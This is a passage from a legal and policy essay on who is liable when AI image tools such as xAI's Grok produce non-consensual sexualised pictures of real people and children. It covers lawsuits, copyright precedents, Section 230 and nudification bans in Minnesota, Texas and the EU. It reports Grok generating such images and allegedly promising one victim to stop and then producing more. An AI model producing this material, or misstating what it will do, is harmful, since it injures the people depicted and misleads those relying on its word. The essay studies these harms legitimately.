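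The states also have to show that the companies' assurances were misleading. Oregon cites X's "zero tolerance" policy on child sexual exploitation. xAI could reply that a rule against something is not a promise that it will never happen. X's 14 January announcement of new limits on the Grok account was more specific, but Virginia calls it misleading because people could still make non-consensual sexualised images in Grok's app and on its website. Even if the announcement was accurate about the account on X, it could have given readers the false impression that Grok had stopped producing these images everywhere.

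The penalty depends on what the courts count as a violation. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic counted separately. At the maximum of $25,000 per violation, 40 violations would cost $1 million and 100,000 would cost $2.5 billion. New Mexico's cases against Meta show how large the totals can become. One produced the $375 million verdict of March 2026. Claims Journal reported that in another, over what Meta had told Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, a judge ordered the company in October to pay $25 billion. Meta said it would appeal.

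Both states also want the companies to give up what they gained. For Oregon, that means any profits from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X that can make sexualized* (Nanguneri, 2026). This remedy targets the incentive behind a chosen harm. In the invented example, it would remove the $24 million no matter how many of the people pictured had sued. Working out which of Grok's profits came from unlawful use would be much harder than in the example.

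Deception law leaves a serious gap in addressing harms that developers choose, because it punishes companies only when what they sell differs from what they promised. A nudification service that openly advertises what it does has misled nobody. If states relied on deception law alone, companies could protect themselves by promising less. Oregon's claim that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unconscionable would close some of this gap if the court accepts it. Even a complete victory might bring little to the women and children in the pictures, because civil penalties go to the state.

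### Europe's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles by legislation some questions that are still disputed in American courts. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial modification can bring a product under the new ones.

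The directive covers software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet, but excludes free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard refers to the public at large, so a nudification company would not help its case by showing that its own customers expected the result. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and claimants don't have to propose an alternative design or prove that anyone was careless.

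If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. The presumption could be especially valuable where records of launch approvals and filter experiments are the best proof of what went wrong.

The directive is narrower in the kinds of harm it covers. It allows compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, and some loss of property and personal data. A woman who develops depression after her colleagues share a fake nude of her could qualify, but if she were humiliated without becoming ill, she would need to rely on national privacy law. The directive's recitals also state that information, such as the contents of media files, is not a product. A developer might argue that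 a generated picture is only information, while the claimant would answer that the defect is in the generator.

Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault, so a developer that chose a harm owes the same compensation as one that overlooked it. A European claimant may find it easier than an American one to prove a defect, but the directive provides no punitive damages, so the award will not reflect what the company knew.

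## Responsibility for what users do with a feature

A developer can admit that its image tool is risky and still deny responsibility for a particular picture, because a user chose the photograph and typed the request. When Virginia and Oregon sued, xAI took this position and blamed users for "deliberately violating our Terms of Service", Silverman reported.

The defence that users are responsible for how they use a feature is a serious one. Most people use image editors lawfully, and a developer can't tell in advance who won't. The user, not the developer, has the victim's photograph and wants to humiliate her. Camera makers aren't held liable for voyeurs' crimes, although they know that some customers will commit them. If foreseeing misuse were enough for liability, nobody could safely sell a general-purpose tool.

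Much of the American law on when a company is responsible for what its users do comes from copyright cases, in which courts decided when a company is liable for its customers' illegal copying. Lawyers call this secondary liability.

### Video recorders and file sharing

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), copyright owners sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder. People could use the machine to record a television programme and watch it later, which the Supreme Court considered lawful, or to copy programmes and sell them, which was unlawful. The Court held that selling the recorder to the public did not make Sony liable, because it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Because this test concerns what a product can do, a developer wouldn't lose its protection just because most of the pictures its tool made were abusive.

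*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) limited the protection. Two companies distributed software that let people copy files from one another's computers. It had lawful uses, but people mainly used it to share music and films illegally. The Court held that a jury could find the companies liable anyway, because they had encouraged the illegal use. This is inducement, which means promoting or shaping a product so that others use it to break the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor lists the evidence that counted against the companies in her separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026):

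- They advertised their software to people who had used earlier services for illegal copying.
- They decided not to add filters or other measures against it.
- Their revenue depended on heavy use of the software.

The advertising was essential to the inducement claim in *Grokster*, because the Court said that failing to prevent infringement could not establish liability on its own. A missing safeguard can support such a claim, but the claimant also needs evidence that the company encouraged the unlawful use.

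### Knowledge without purpose

Two recent decisions have favored companies that knew about misuse but didn't encourage it. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that seven American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales to drug cartels. A federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had broken the law themselves by helping dealers sell guns illegally.

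The justices had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But a person is liable for aiding a crime only if he takes part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about". A merchant who knows that a fraction of his customers will misuse his goods doesn't meet that test, even if he could do more to stop them.

The Court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conduct was enough for a conviction in *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. It offered him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and continued after federal officials warned it that doctors were using it as a source of illegal drugs.

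*Cox* applied similar reasoning to the internet provider Cox, which had about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of illegal copying on its customers' connections. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. It replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

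In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to infringement.

This rule does not cover harms that a developer chose to accept but did not encourage. Sotomayor, joined by one other justice, objected to the restriction, citing tort law's broader definition of intent, which could cover someone who hands a gun to a person they know will shoot somebody with it. But she agreed that the evidence against Cox did not prove intent.

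Neither decision controls a typical lawsuit over a fake nude. *Smith & Wesson* concerns federal criminal law and a statute about guns, and *Cox* concerns copyright. People suing xAI rely largely on state law, and claims such as negligence and design defect don't require proof that the company wanted the harm. The decisions still matter because judges may borrow their reasoning, and because they will directly affect AI companies in copyright disputes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of people using generative AI to make pictures that infringe existing works.

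### Section 230 and the maker of the picture

An online company's first defence is often Section 230, a 1996 federal law that forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law doesn't apply to intellectual property claims, such as those over copyright. If a man posts a fake nude of a colleague on a forum, she can sue him but usually not the forum. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the law even to Backpage, a classified advertising site, in a suit by girls whom traffickers had advertised there.

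A service loses this protection for material it helped make unlawful. The leading case, decided in 2008 by the federal appeals court for the western states, involved Roommates.com, a site for finding roommates. Users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and the site used the answers to decide which listings to show them. Fair housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

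The court held that Section 230 did not protect the compulsory questions or the search system built on them, because the company had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. It held that Section 230 did protect an open comment box, where users wrote whatever they liked. In 2012 the company won on unrelated grounds, when the court decided that the housing laws didn't cover the choice of a roommate. The distinction between the questions and the comment box remains influential.

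An image generator has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a forum. The user supplies a photograph of a clothed woman and a short request, and the developer's model generates the naked body. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider, and more than one party can qualify. Baldocchi writes in *Defective by Design* that the law protects platforms offering generative AI. That is plausible when a platform only hosts a picture, but hard to reconcile with the statute's wording when the platform's own software made it.

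A developer could reply that its model is like the comment box, because it only carries out what the user writes. This argument is much more convincing if the user described the unlawful content in detail than if the model added something the user never requested, as The Verge's journalist reported of Grok's topless videos.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed a lawsuit on 18 November 2026 that involves both making and hosting images. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports her allegations that X users asked Grok to sexualise a photograph she had posted, and that it replied with pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab. She also alleges that after she reported the pictures, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

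Section 230 is a weak defense against the claim that xAI made the pictures. X Corp., the subsidiary that runs the social network, could use it more effectively against the claim that it left the pictures online, by arguing that xAI or the users provided them. The plaintiff could answer that the two companies have the same owner and built Grok into X together.

### Four features under the tests

The copyright and aiding-and-abetting cases offer a way to compare features, but a court could decide a privacy or negligence claim differently.

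| Feature | Does it have substantial lawful uses? | Has the developer encouraged the unlawful use? | Likely secondary liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image editor | Yes | No | No |
| Editor advertised as "spicy" | Yes, such as nudes of invented adults | Only if the promotion points to real people | Depends on the promotion |
| Ready-made undress button for uploaded photographs | Few | Yes, the button invites it | Yes |
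| Editor kept unchanged after notice | Yes | Not by inaction alone | Probably not under *Cox* |

Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports the states' allegation. Proving it wouldn't by itself establish inducement, because the word "spicy" promotes sexual content, most of which is lawful. Mexico similarly argued that the gun makers chose designs and Spanish-language names that appealed to cartels, and the Court answered that law-abiding customers liked them too.

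Promoting the editing trend on X would be better evidence of inducement. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) argues that Musk "played into and promoted" it. His bikini picture showed only himself, so he could say he was joking at his own expense. The claimants would answer that he drew attention to the function while people were using it on others. Even so, the post is weaker evidence than the advertisements in *Grokster*, which were aimed at people known for illegal copying. Messages showing that xAI planned the post to increase such edits would make the case much stronger.

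The undress button resembles Roommates.com's compulsory questions because the developer has chosen the unlawful option in advance and the user only has to tap it. A text prompt is closer to the site's comment box. If the button is part of a larger editor, the developer will point to the editor's other uses, as Sony could with the Betamax. That shouldn't help much, because lawful uses didn't protect the companies in *Grokster*.

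These cases depart furthest from common intuition in how they treat notice. Cox received over 160,000 notices, kept most of the customers involved and still won. But Cox could see only which connection had been used, not who had used it, and it couldn't directly control what people did online. By contrast, xAI receives the request and the photograph, and its own model makes the result. The Court's distinction between helping a wrong and failing to prevent one fits Cox better than it fits a company that keeps producing the pictures.

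The claimants could also compare xAI's January 2026 paywall with the pharmacy's sales methods. However, X invited both lawful and unlawful users to subscribe, and treating all dealers the same helped the gun makers. The paywall would be stronger evidence if internal records showed that xAI expected abusive users to pay.

### xAI's lawsuits against users

xAI has taken its argument about users to court. In July 2026 it sued a man who faced charges of sexually exploiting minors, in one of the first cases an AI company has brought against a user for allegedly making explicit material. According to Geo News' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026), the company alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to turn them into sexual images. It calls this "a calculated scheme to weaponise Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends". It wants damages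 and an order banning him from Grok.

If the allegations are true, the man deserves most of the blame, but xAI could still share it, because the law can hold two parties responsible for one injury. xAI says that he exposed it to legal risk and harmed its reputation, and the damages would go to the company rather than to the people in the pictures.

xAI says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures support its claim to enforce its rules. They also show that it can connect abusive requests to particular accounts on a large scale, which makes it harder for xAI to present itself as a distant supplier like Cox.

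xAI has also sued a woman who says she is a victim. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexualised images of her, including some that depicted her as a child. xAI responded with its own suit in Texas, arguing that she had broken X's user agreement by suing in New York.

According to Baldocchi, St. Clair alleges that Grok agreed to stop making such images when she objected, but then made many more. Her objection is more useful as evidence than Grok's reply because it concerned one identifiable person. If she can prove that someone at the company saw it, her evidence of the company's knowledge will be much more specific than Mexico's was against the gun makers.

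### The cases against xAI so far

The rulings in these cases have mostly concerned where they should be heard and whether the claimants can remain anonymous, not whether xAI is liable. In January a federal judge denied St. Clair's request for immediate orders against the company, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). The court later decided to send her case to Texas. In July a judge refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

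A proposed class action in San José has gone better for the claimants. A woman began it in January after Grok turned a photograph of her clothed into one of her in a bikini and posted it on X, where she says it stayed visible for three days. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok sexualised without consent, which could help people who can't afford to sue alone. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) lists her claims, including design defect, negligence, defamation and misuse of her likeness. She alleges that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when Bloomberg asked for comment.

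The case now has four plaintiffs. The judge let them keep their pseudonyms because their fear of threats and retaliation was reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). By late September he had also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

xAI based its request for a transfer on X's terms, which send disputes to courts in northern Texas. KQED reported its argument that three of the claimants had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms. The fourth is not alleged to use X at all. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor. As her case shows, a company can't rely on every person in its pictures having accepted its terms.

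Another San José judge held in August that even a Grok user had not accepted xAI's terms. In that privacy case, the judge found the notices on Grok's sign-up page and chat screen too inconspicuous to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*. The reasoning could also weaken xAI's claims against abusive users, because someone who never accepted a contract can't have broken it. Criminal law would still apply to those users.

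Three Tennessee teenagers started a separate class action, and two more claimants joined in July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports the claim that one woman's stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from a single photograph of her at about 11. The five accuse xAI of negligence, defective design and producing CSAM itself. If a court accepts that xAI was the producer, it won't need to decide whether the company induced anyone to make the material. xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

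Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI knowingly allows abusive images and uses them to train Grok. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a claim in the High Court in London also tests whether a developer is responsible for what its users make.

### Would broader liability chill general-purpose tools?

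A developer that has to pay for every misuse, but earns little from any one lawful use, has reason to block whatever looks doubtful. A swimwear shop might then be unable to edit its own catalogue. Small developers might leave the market because they couldn't afford one large verdict. The same worry influenced *Sony*, since a ruling against the Betamax could have kept a useful machine from people who only wanted to watch a programme later. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could reconsider whether *Cox* strikes the right balance between protecting such technologies and protecting the people whose rights their users violate.

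The objection is persuasive against a rule that holds developers liable for all misuse, but much weaker against liability for a specific decision, such as leaving out a practical block on undressing real people. Michigan Public reports that Google and OpenAI, like xAI, updated their image tools in 2025 in ways that let users put people in bikinis. By July 2026 both companies' chatbots refused the request "put her in a bikini" and remained general-purpose products. The comparison helps xAI's case a little, because its competitors had made a similar mistake, but it also suggests that a company can fix the problem without withdrawing the tool.

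Suing only the users is also a poor substitute. In *Cox* the Court acknowledged that pursuing individual infringers "does little to stem the tide", and music companies have far more money for lawsuits than most people depicted in fake nudes. Many victims would first have to find out who was behind an anonymous account. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, could make such suits more worthwhile by letting victims claim at least $150,000 from individuals who knowingly make or share sexual forgeries of them. But it wouldn't help a victim who can't identify the user, or whose abuser has no money.

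The chill argument is strongest for models that people download, because the developer can't see their requests or withdraw the copies. Sony was in a similar position once it had sold a recorder. The Tennessee teenagers have nonetheless added Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, to their lawsuit. They say an app used to make images of them relied on the company's technology, and that the company could have restricted its recent models but chose not to.

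Stability AI said it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022. Some users complained of censorship. Researchers found that the version was much less popular than those before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher proportion of sexual content. The claimants' lawyer argues that the company dropped the restrictions to win users back. Stability AI says that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

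The episode supports both sides of the debate over liability. It shows that a developer can lose customers by adding a safeguard, as opponents of liability warn, but also that this developer knew how to build one. The lower popularity doesn't prove why the company changed its approach, since the versions may have differed in other ways. The company's records from between the two releases would be better evidence of its reasons.

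## Laws that ban a tool by its purpose, its function or its missing safeguards

Lawmakers in Britain, several American states and the European Union have banned some image generators, so that authorities can act against the tool without waiting for a victim to sue. They had to define the banned tools in a way that excluded ordinary photo editors, which use much of the same technology. Some of these laws ban a tool based on what its maker built it for (a purpose test), some on what it lets people do (a function test), and some on whether the maker built in reasonable protection (a safeguards test).

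### Purpose tests in England and Wales, Texas and Tennessee

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime in England and Wales to create, possess or distribute a generator of child sexual abuse images. Mai and colleagues explain that the offence covers programs and services made with the intention of producing such images, but not those merely capable of it. The Act also creates an offence for generators of non-consensual intimate images.

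The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Tennessee's HB 0769 applies to people who knowingly possess, distribute or produce a tool designed for creating CSAM. The Tennessee law doesn't cover an app that digitally undresses adults, even if its maker openly advertises that use.

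The word "sole" makes the Texas rule especially narrow. The owner of an undressing app could add a feature for changing hair colour and argue that the app now has two purposes. A judge might dismiss that as a trick, but the argument is much stronger for a genuine photo editor whose owner also hoped to profit from people using it to create undressed images.

These laws cover only part of chosen harm. They apply to a developer that built a tool to produce abusive images, but not to one that went ahead knowing its users would produce them. Most of the evidence against xAI concerns what the company knew, and would do little to show that it built Grok's image editor to undress people. This narrow scope is easier to defend in criminal law, because general-purpose developers shouldn't face prison for what their customers do.

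### How prosecutors might prove a purpose

Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions to draw on in either country, so nobody yet knows how much evidence a court will want.

Advertising is the most direct evidence of a tool's purpose, as when a company promises customers that it can undress anyone. But a developer can leave such claims out of its advertising, and none of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested mentioned nudification in their store descriptions. Investigators would have to check other evidence, such as advertisements on other platforms, replies to customers and the search terms the company paid for.

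A product's defaults are harder to disguise. If an app opens on an undress button, or returns a nude when the user uploads a photograph and types nothing, someone at the company has probably seen that behaviour and approved it. The company could reply that the default came with a model it licensed from somebody else, but that is believable only for the first few days after launch.

Technical evidence of a model's purpose comes mainly from what it specialises in, which is easiest to examine in add-on files such as LoRAs. Researchers can test whether a model was trained on a particular picture, and Mai and colleagues report that such tests work better on small add-ons trained closely on a few images, as abusive ones often are. The tests still wrongly flag too many models to be reliable in court. Training software also records its settings in the finished file, and researchers have found that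 the settings of explicit add-ons differ from those of other add-ons.

In an NCII case, prosecutors may have to show that the add-on learned a particular woman's face together with nude or sexualised images. Proving this is still an unsolved technical problem. If police seized a computer that held a generator but no prompts or finished pictures, they could establish what the generator can do, but they would have little evidence of what its owner made it for.

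### Minnesota's function test

Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, software or another service, whatever its purpose. They may not let users nudify an image of an identifiable person, nudify one on a user's behalf or advertise such a service. The law took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on xAI's lawsuit challenging the law.

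The law works well against developers that hide their purpose or merely tolerate the abuse, because the state doesn't have to prove what a company wanted. But it may treat a company whose filter occasionally fails like one that never had a filter. The company with the filter could argue that it doesn't "allow" what it is trying to block. If courts rejected that argument and counted every picture separately, 20 pictures that slipped past a good filter would cost the company $10 million.

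The law exempts services that require a user's technical skill, defined as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human ...". This protects conventional editing software, which a skilled person can use to paint a fake nude by hand. The exemption will be harder to apply to downloadable models. Running one may take some expertise, but a volunteer can write a simple interface that removes the need for it. The model's developer might then lose the exemption without having changed anything.

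### xAI's constitutional challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech", as Cortright (2026), in *xAI Argues Minnesota’s Ban on ‘Nudification’ Violates the First Amendment*, reported. A law is content-based if it restricts speech because of what the speech expresses, and American courts usually strike down such laws unless they are narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. A law is overbroad if it also prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech.

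On 31 July, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. On 4 September, he also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. He found that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The state can therefore fine companies while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. xAI filed a notice of appeal the same day.

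Both rulings rested mainly on delay and the lack of urgent harm, so they don't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI says explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, which makes it less obvious what speech xAI would lose. The company could answer that a filter strict enough to avoid $500,000 penalties would also block lawful pictures, such as nudes of invented adults who happen to resemble a real person.

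Minnesota can reply that *Ashcroft* doesn't help xAI, because that case protected virtual images without a victim and Minnesota's law covers only identifiable people. A function test is still more vulnerable to the overbreadth argument than a safeguards test, because a company can satisfy a safeguards test by taking reasonable care.

### The EU's ban

The European Union's ban combines a purpose test with a safeguards test. It is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Parliament approved the package in its final vote by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. That vote doesn't measure support for the ban alone, because the package also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

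The ban applies to AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or showing the person in "sexually explicit activities". The ban permits such material only with the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that someone who publishes a photograph of herself has not consented to a sexual version of it, and that labelling the result as fictional doesn't change that. A separate provision bans systems that produce CSAM, with no exception for consent.

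A company that supplies such a system breaks the law only if it meets one of two conditions:

- **Purpose:** producing the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system".
- **Missing safeguards:** the system's design, training or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it and to "correct observed or reported misuse".

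The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what its provider states in instructions, promotional material and technical documents. A company that never mentions undressing might therefore avoid the purpose condition, but it would still have to meet the safeguards condition. The regulator would need to prove only that the abuse was foreseeable, not that the company knew about it. The ban therefore covers some careless developers as well as those that chose the harm.

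### What counts as an adequate safeguard

One of the regulation's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people use the product, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. Developers also have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. They need to run tests to show that their safeguards meet these requirements. Under another recital, red-teaming for CSAM is acceptable where national law provides a defence.

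Developers can object that "reasonable" has no definite meaning. The regulation is inconsistent, since the binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A filter that stops 99.9% of a million requests lets 1,000 through, which might satisfy the recital but not the article. A cautious company facing a large fine may block more than the law requires.

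Supporters of the wording can point out that courts already apply similar standards in negligence and product liability cases. A fixed number would also give companies a target to design for, as the European Court of Auditors feared with car emissions. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots already refuse bikini requests, so a developer whose tool undresses women completely could hardly claim that no workable safeguard exists. The vagueness is a problem for companies with imperfect filters, but it makes little difference to a company that has no filter.

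On 2 December, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and it is accepting comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The draft guidelines may narrow the dispute but are unlikely to end it. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines on the AI Act's earlier bans are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

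### What the EU ban leaves out

While lawmakers were negotiating the ban, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported it in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but warned against including legitimate uses. The final recital exempts several, such as medical imaging and virtual try-on tools for clothes that don't expose intimate parts, and also excludes cartoonish pictures. The European Union relies on such limits to argue that the ban is a proportionate restriction on free expression.

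The measure lets a company offer a tool for making intimate pictures if it reliably collects proof of consent from the person shown. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, therefore slightly overstated its scope when he called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

The ban also excludes partially nude pictures that show no intimate parts. This gap is serious because many of the images Grok posted in January showed women in bikinis or underwear. Some would still be illegal, since exposed buttocks count as intimate parts and transparent clothing may hide very little. But a developer could deliberately offer a tool that edits pictures to put any woman in an ordinary bikini without breaking the EU ban. Minnesota's law has a similar limit, because it covers only realistic intimate parts that the original image didn't show.

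### Enforcing the ban

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% is the higher amount for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the AI Act sets the maximum at the lower of the two amounts. A nudification company with a turnover of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €70,000, so an order to withdraw the app could matter more than the fine.

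National authorities share enforcement with the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office supervises systems that a corporate group has built on its own general-purpose model, and systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok on X appears to fall into both categories. A national authority would usually supervise a small app built on another company's model. According to the Commission, people can complain to a national authority or the AI Office, or enforce the ban directly in court.

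The AI Office can demand information and inspect a company's premises, so it depends less on the company's goodwill than a voluntary auditor does. For AI embedded in a large platform, though, it starts with the risk reports and audits required by the Digital Services Act, and X's published reports left Grok out. The AI Office can investigate anyway, but officials may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. A company with something to hide has a reason to refuse, and officials would then have to request the same documents again.

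Small services may be harder to police than Grok. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes how new users can sign up with only an email address and get their first few pictures free. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 members, 46 of them women.

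That figure includes search listings for pages that may never have held such images. Shultz and colleagues found manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app. These pages don't generate images themselves, so the EU ban may not cover them. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them and the misuse of downloadable models. Minnesota's rule against advertising might cover some gateway pages, and the Commission has started asking app stores and search engines how people find the apps.

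### Three products under the three tests

Suppose one company runs a general image model with a weak filter, and users can easily make it undress people. A second company sells a nudification app. A man trains an add-on that makes a general model produce nudes of a former girlfriend, and puts it online for anyone to download.

| Product | Purpose test | Function test | Safeguards test |
|---|---|---|---|
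| General image model with a weak filter | Probably lawful | Banned | Banned if better protection was reasonable |
| Nudification app | Banned, though Texas requires a sole intent | Banned | Banned unless it reliably checks consent |
| Downloadable add-on | Banned if prosecutors can prove its purpose | Uncertain, because its maker may run no service | Uncertain, because the file may not count as an AI system |

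The purpose test does not cover the general model, even though that model could produce far more abusive pictures than the app. The test could also wrongly cover software built to make test images for a detection system, unless the law has an exception like the testing defence planned in England and Wales. The function test covers the general model but could punish a careful developer for a rare failure. The safeguards test is fairer to that developer but would lead to arguments over what was reasonable.

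The function and safeguards tests are both difficult to apply to the add-on because it does nothing until someone combines it with a model. Under the EU rules, a regulator could try to hold the model's developer responsible instead. The case would depend on whether loading an add-on is a "significant technical modification". Loading one can take a user only a few minutes, which suggests that it isn't, but it does change what the model can produce.

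A purpose test works better here because it applies to the man who made the file. The EU's rule on using banned systems may not cover someone who downloads the add-on and makes pictures at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Prosecutors would have to use national criminal law against that person. Purpose tests are therefore useful against people who build specialised tools, but general-purpose products need a safeguards test.

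### The EU's older bans on manipulative AI

Bans on other chosen harms have applied in the EU since 2 February 2025. They include bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The ban on manipulation covers subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. EPR, a European network of disability services, explains that the ban on exploitation protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

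Both bans apply only to systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour, and which cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't always need an internal memo showing that the company intended the distortion, although the phrase "purposefully manipulative" still suggests that intent matters.

The bans could apply to a chatbot that pushes people in debt towards ruinous loans, or to one that encourages children to form romantic attachments to it and uses those attachments to stop them from seeking help. Meta's old standards, which allowed romantic conversations with children, would raise the same question about age, but the regulator would have to show that the conversations changed children's behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm.

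Companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving are a less clear case. De Freitas and colleagues measured an extra minute or so of chatting, which is evidence of changed behaviour but not of significant harm. To show such harm, a regulator would need to follow the same users for months or obtain the company's records of what happened to those who stayed longest.

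## Incident reporting when the company sees no incident

Regulators can enforce a ban only against products they know about, and incident reports are one way they find out about them. But the company usually decides what to report, and it may not report output it chose to allow.

### Leniency for pilots who report mistakes

Proposals for AI incident reporting often draw on aviation. Since 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has invited pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report safety problems confidentially. They send the reports to NASA because the FAA expected to learn more if someone else received them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports may not also work for the FAA or an airline.

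Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not fine people for breaking a rule or suspend their certificates if they reported the event within 10 days and have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The violation must also have been "inadvertent and not deliberate", and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

The FAA also promises not to use a report as evidence against anyone unless it concerns a crime or an accident. This promise covers deliberate violations. If a pilot knowingly flies below the minimum height and reports it, the report stays confidential and the FAA can't use it against him. But if the FAA learns of the flight from radar, it can suspend his certificate, because the programme's leniency doesn't extend to deliberate violations.

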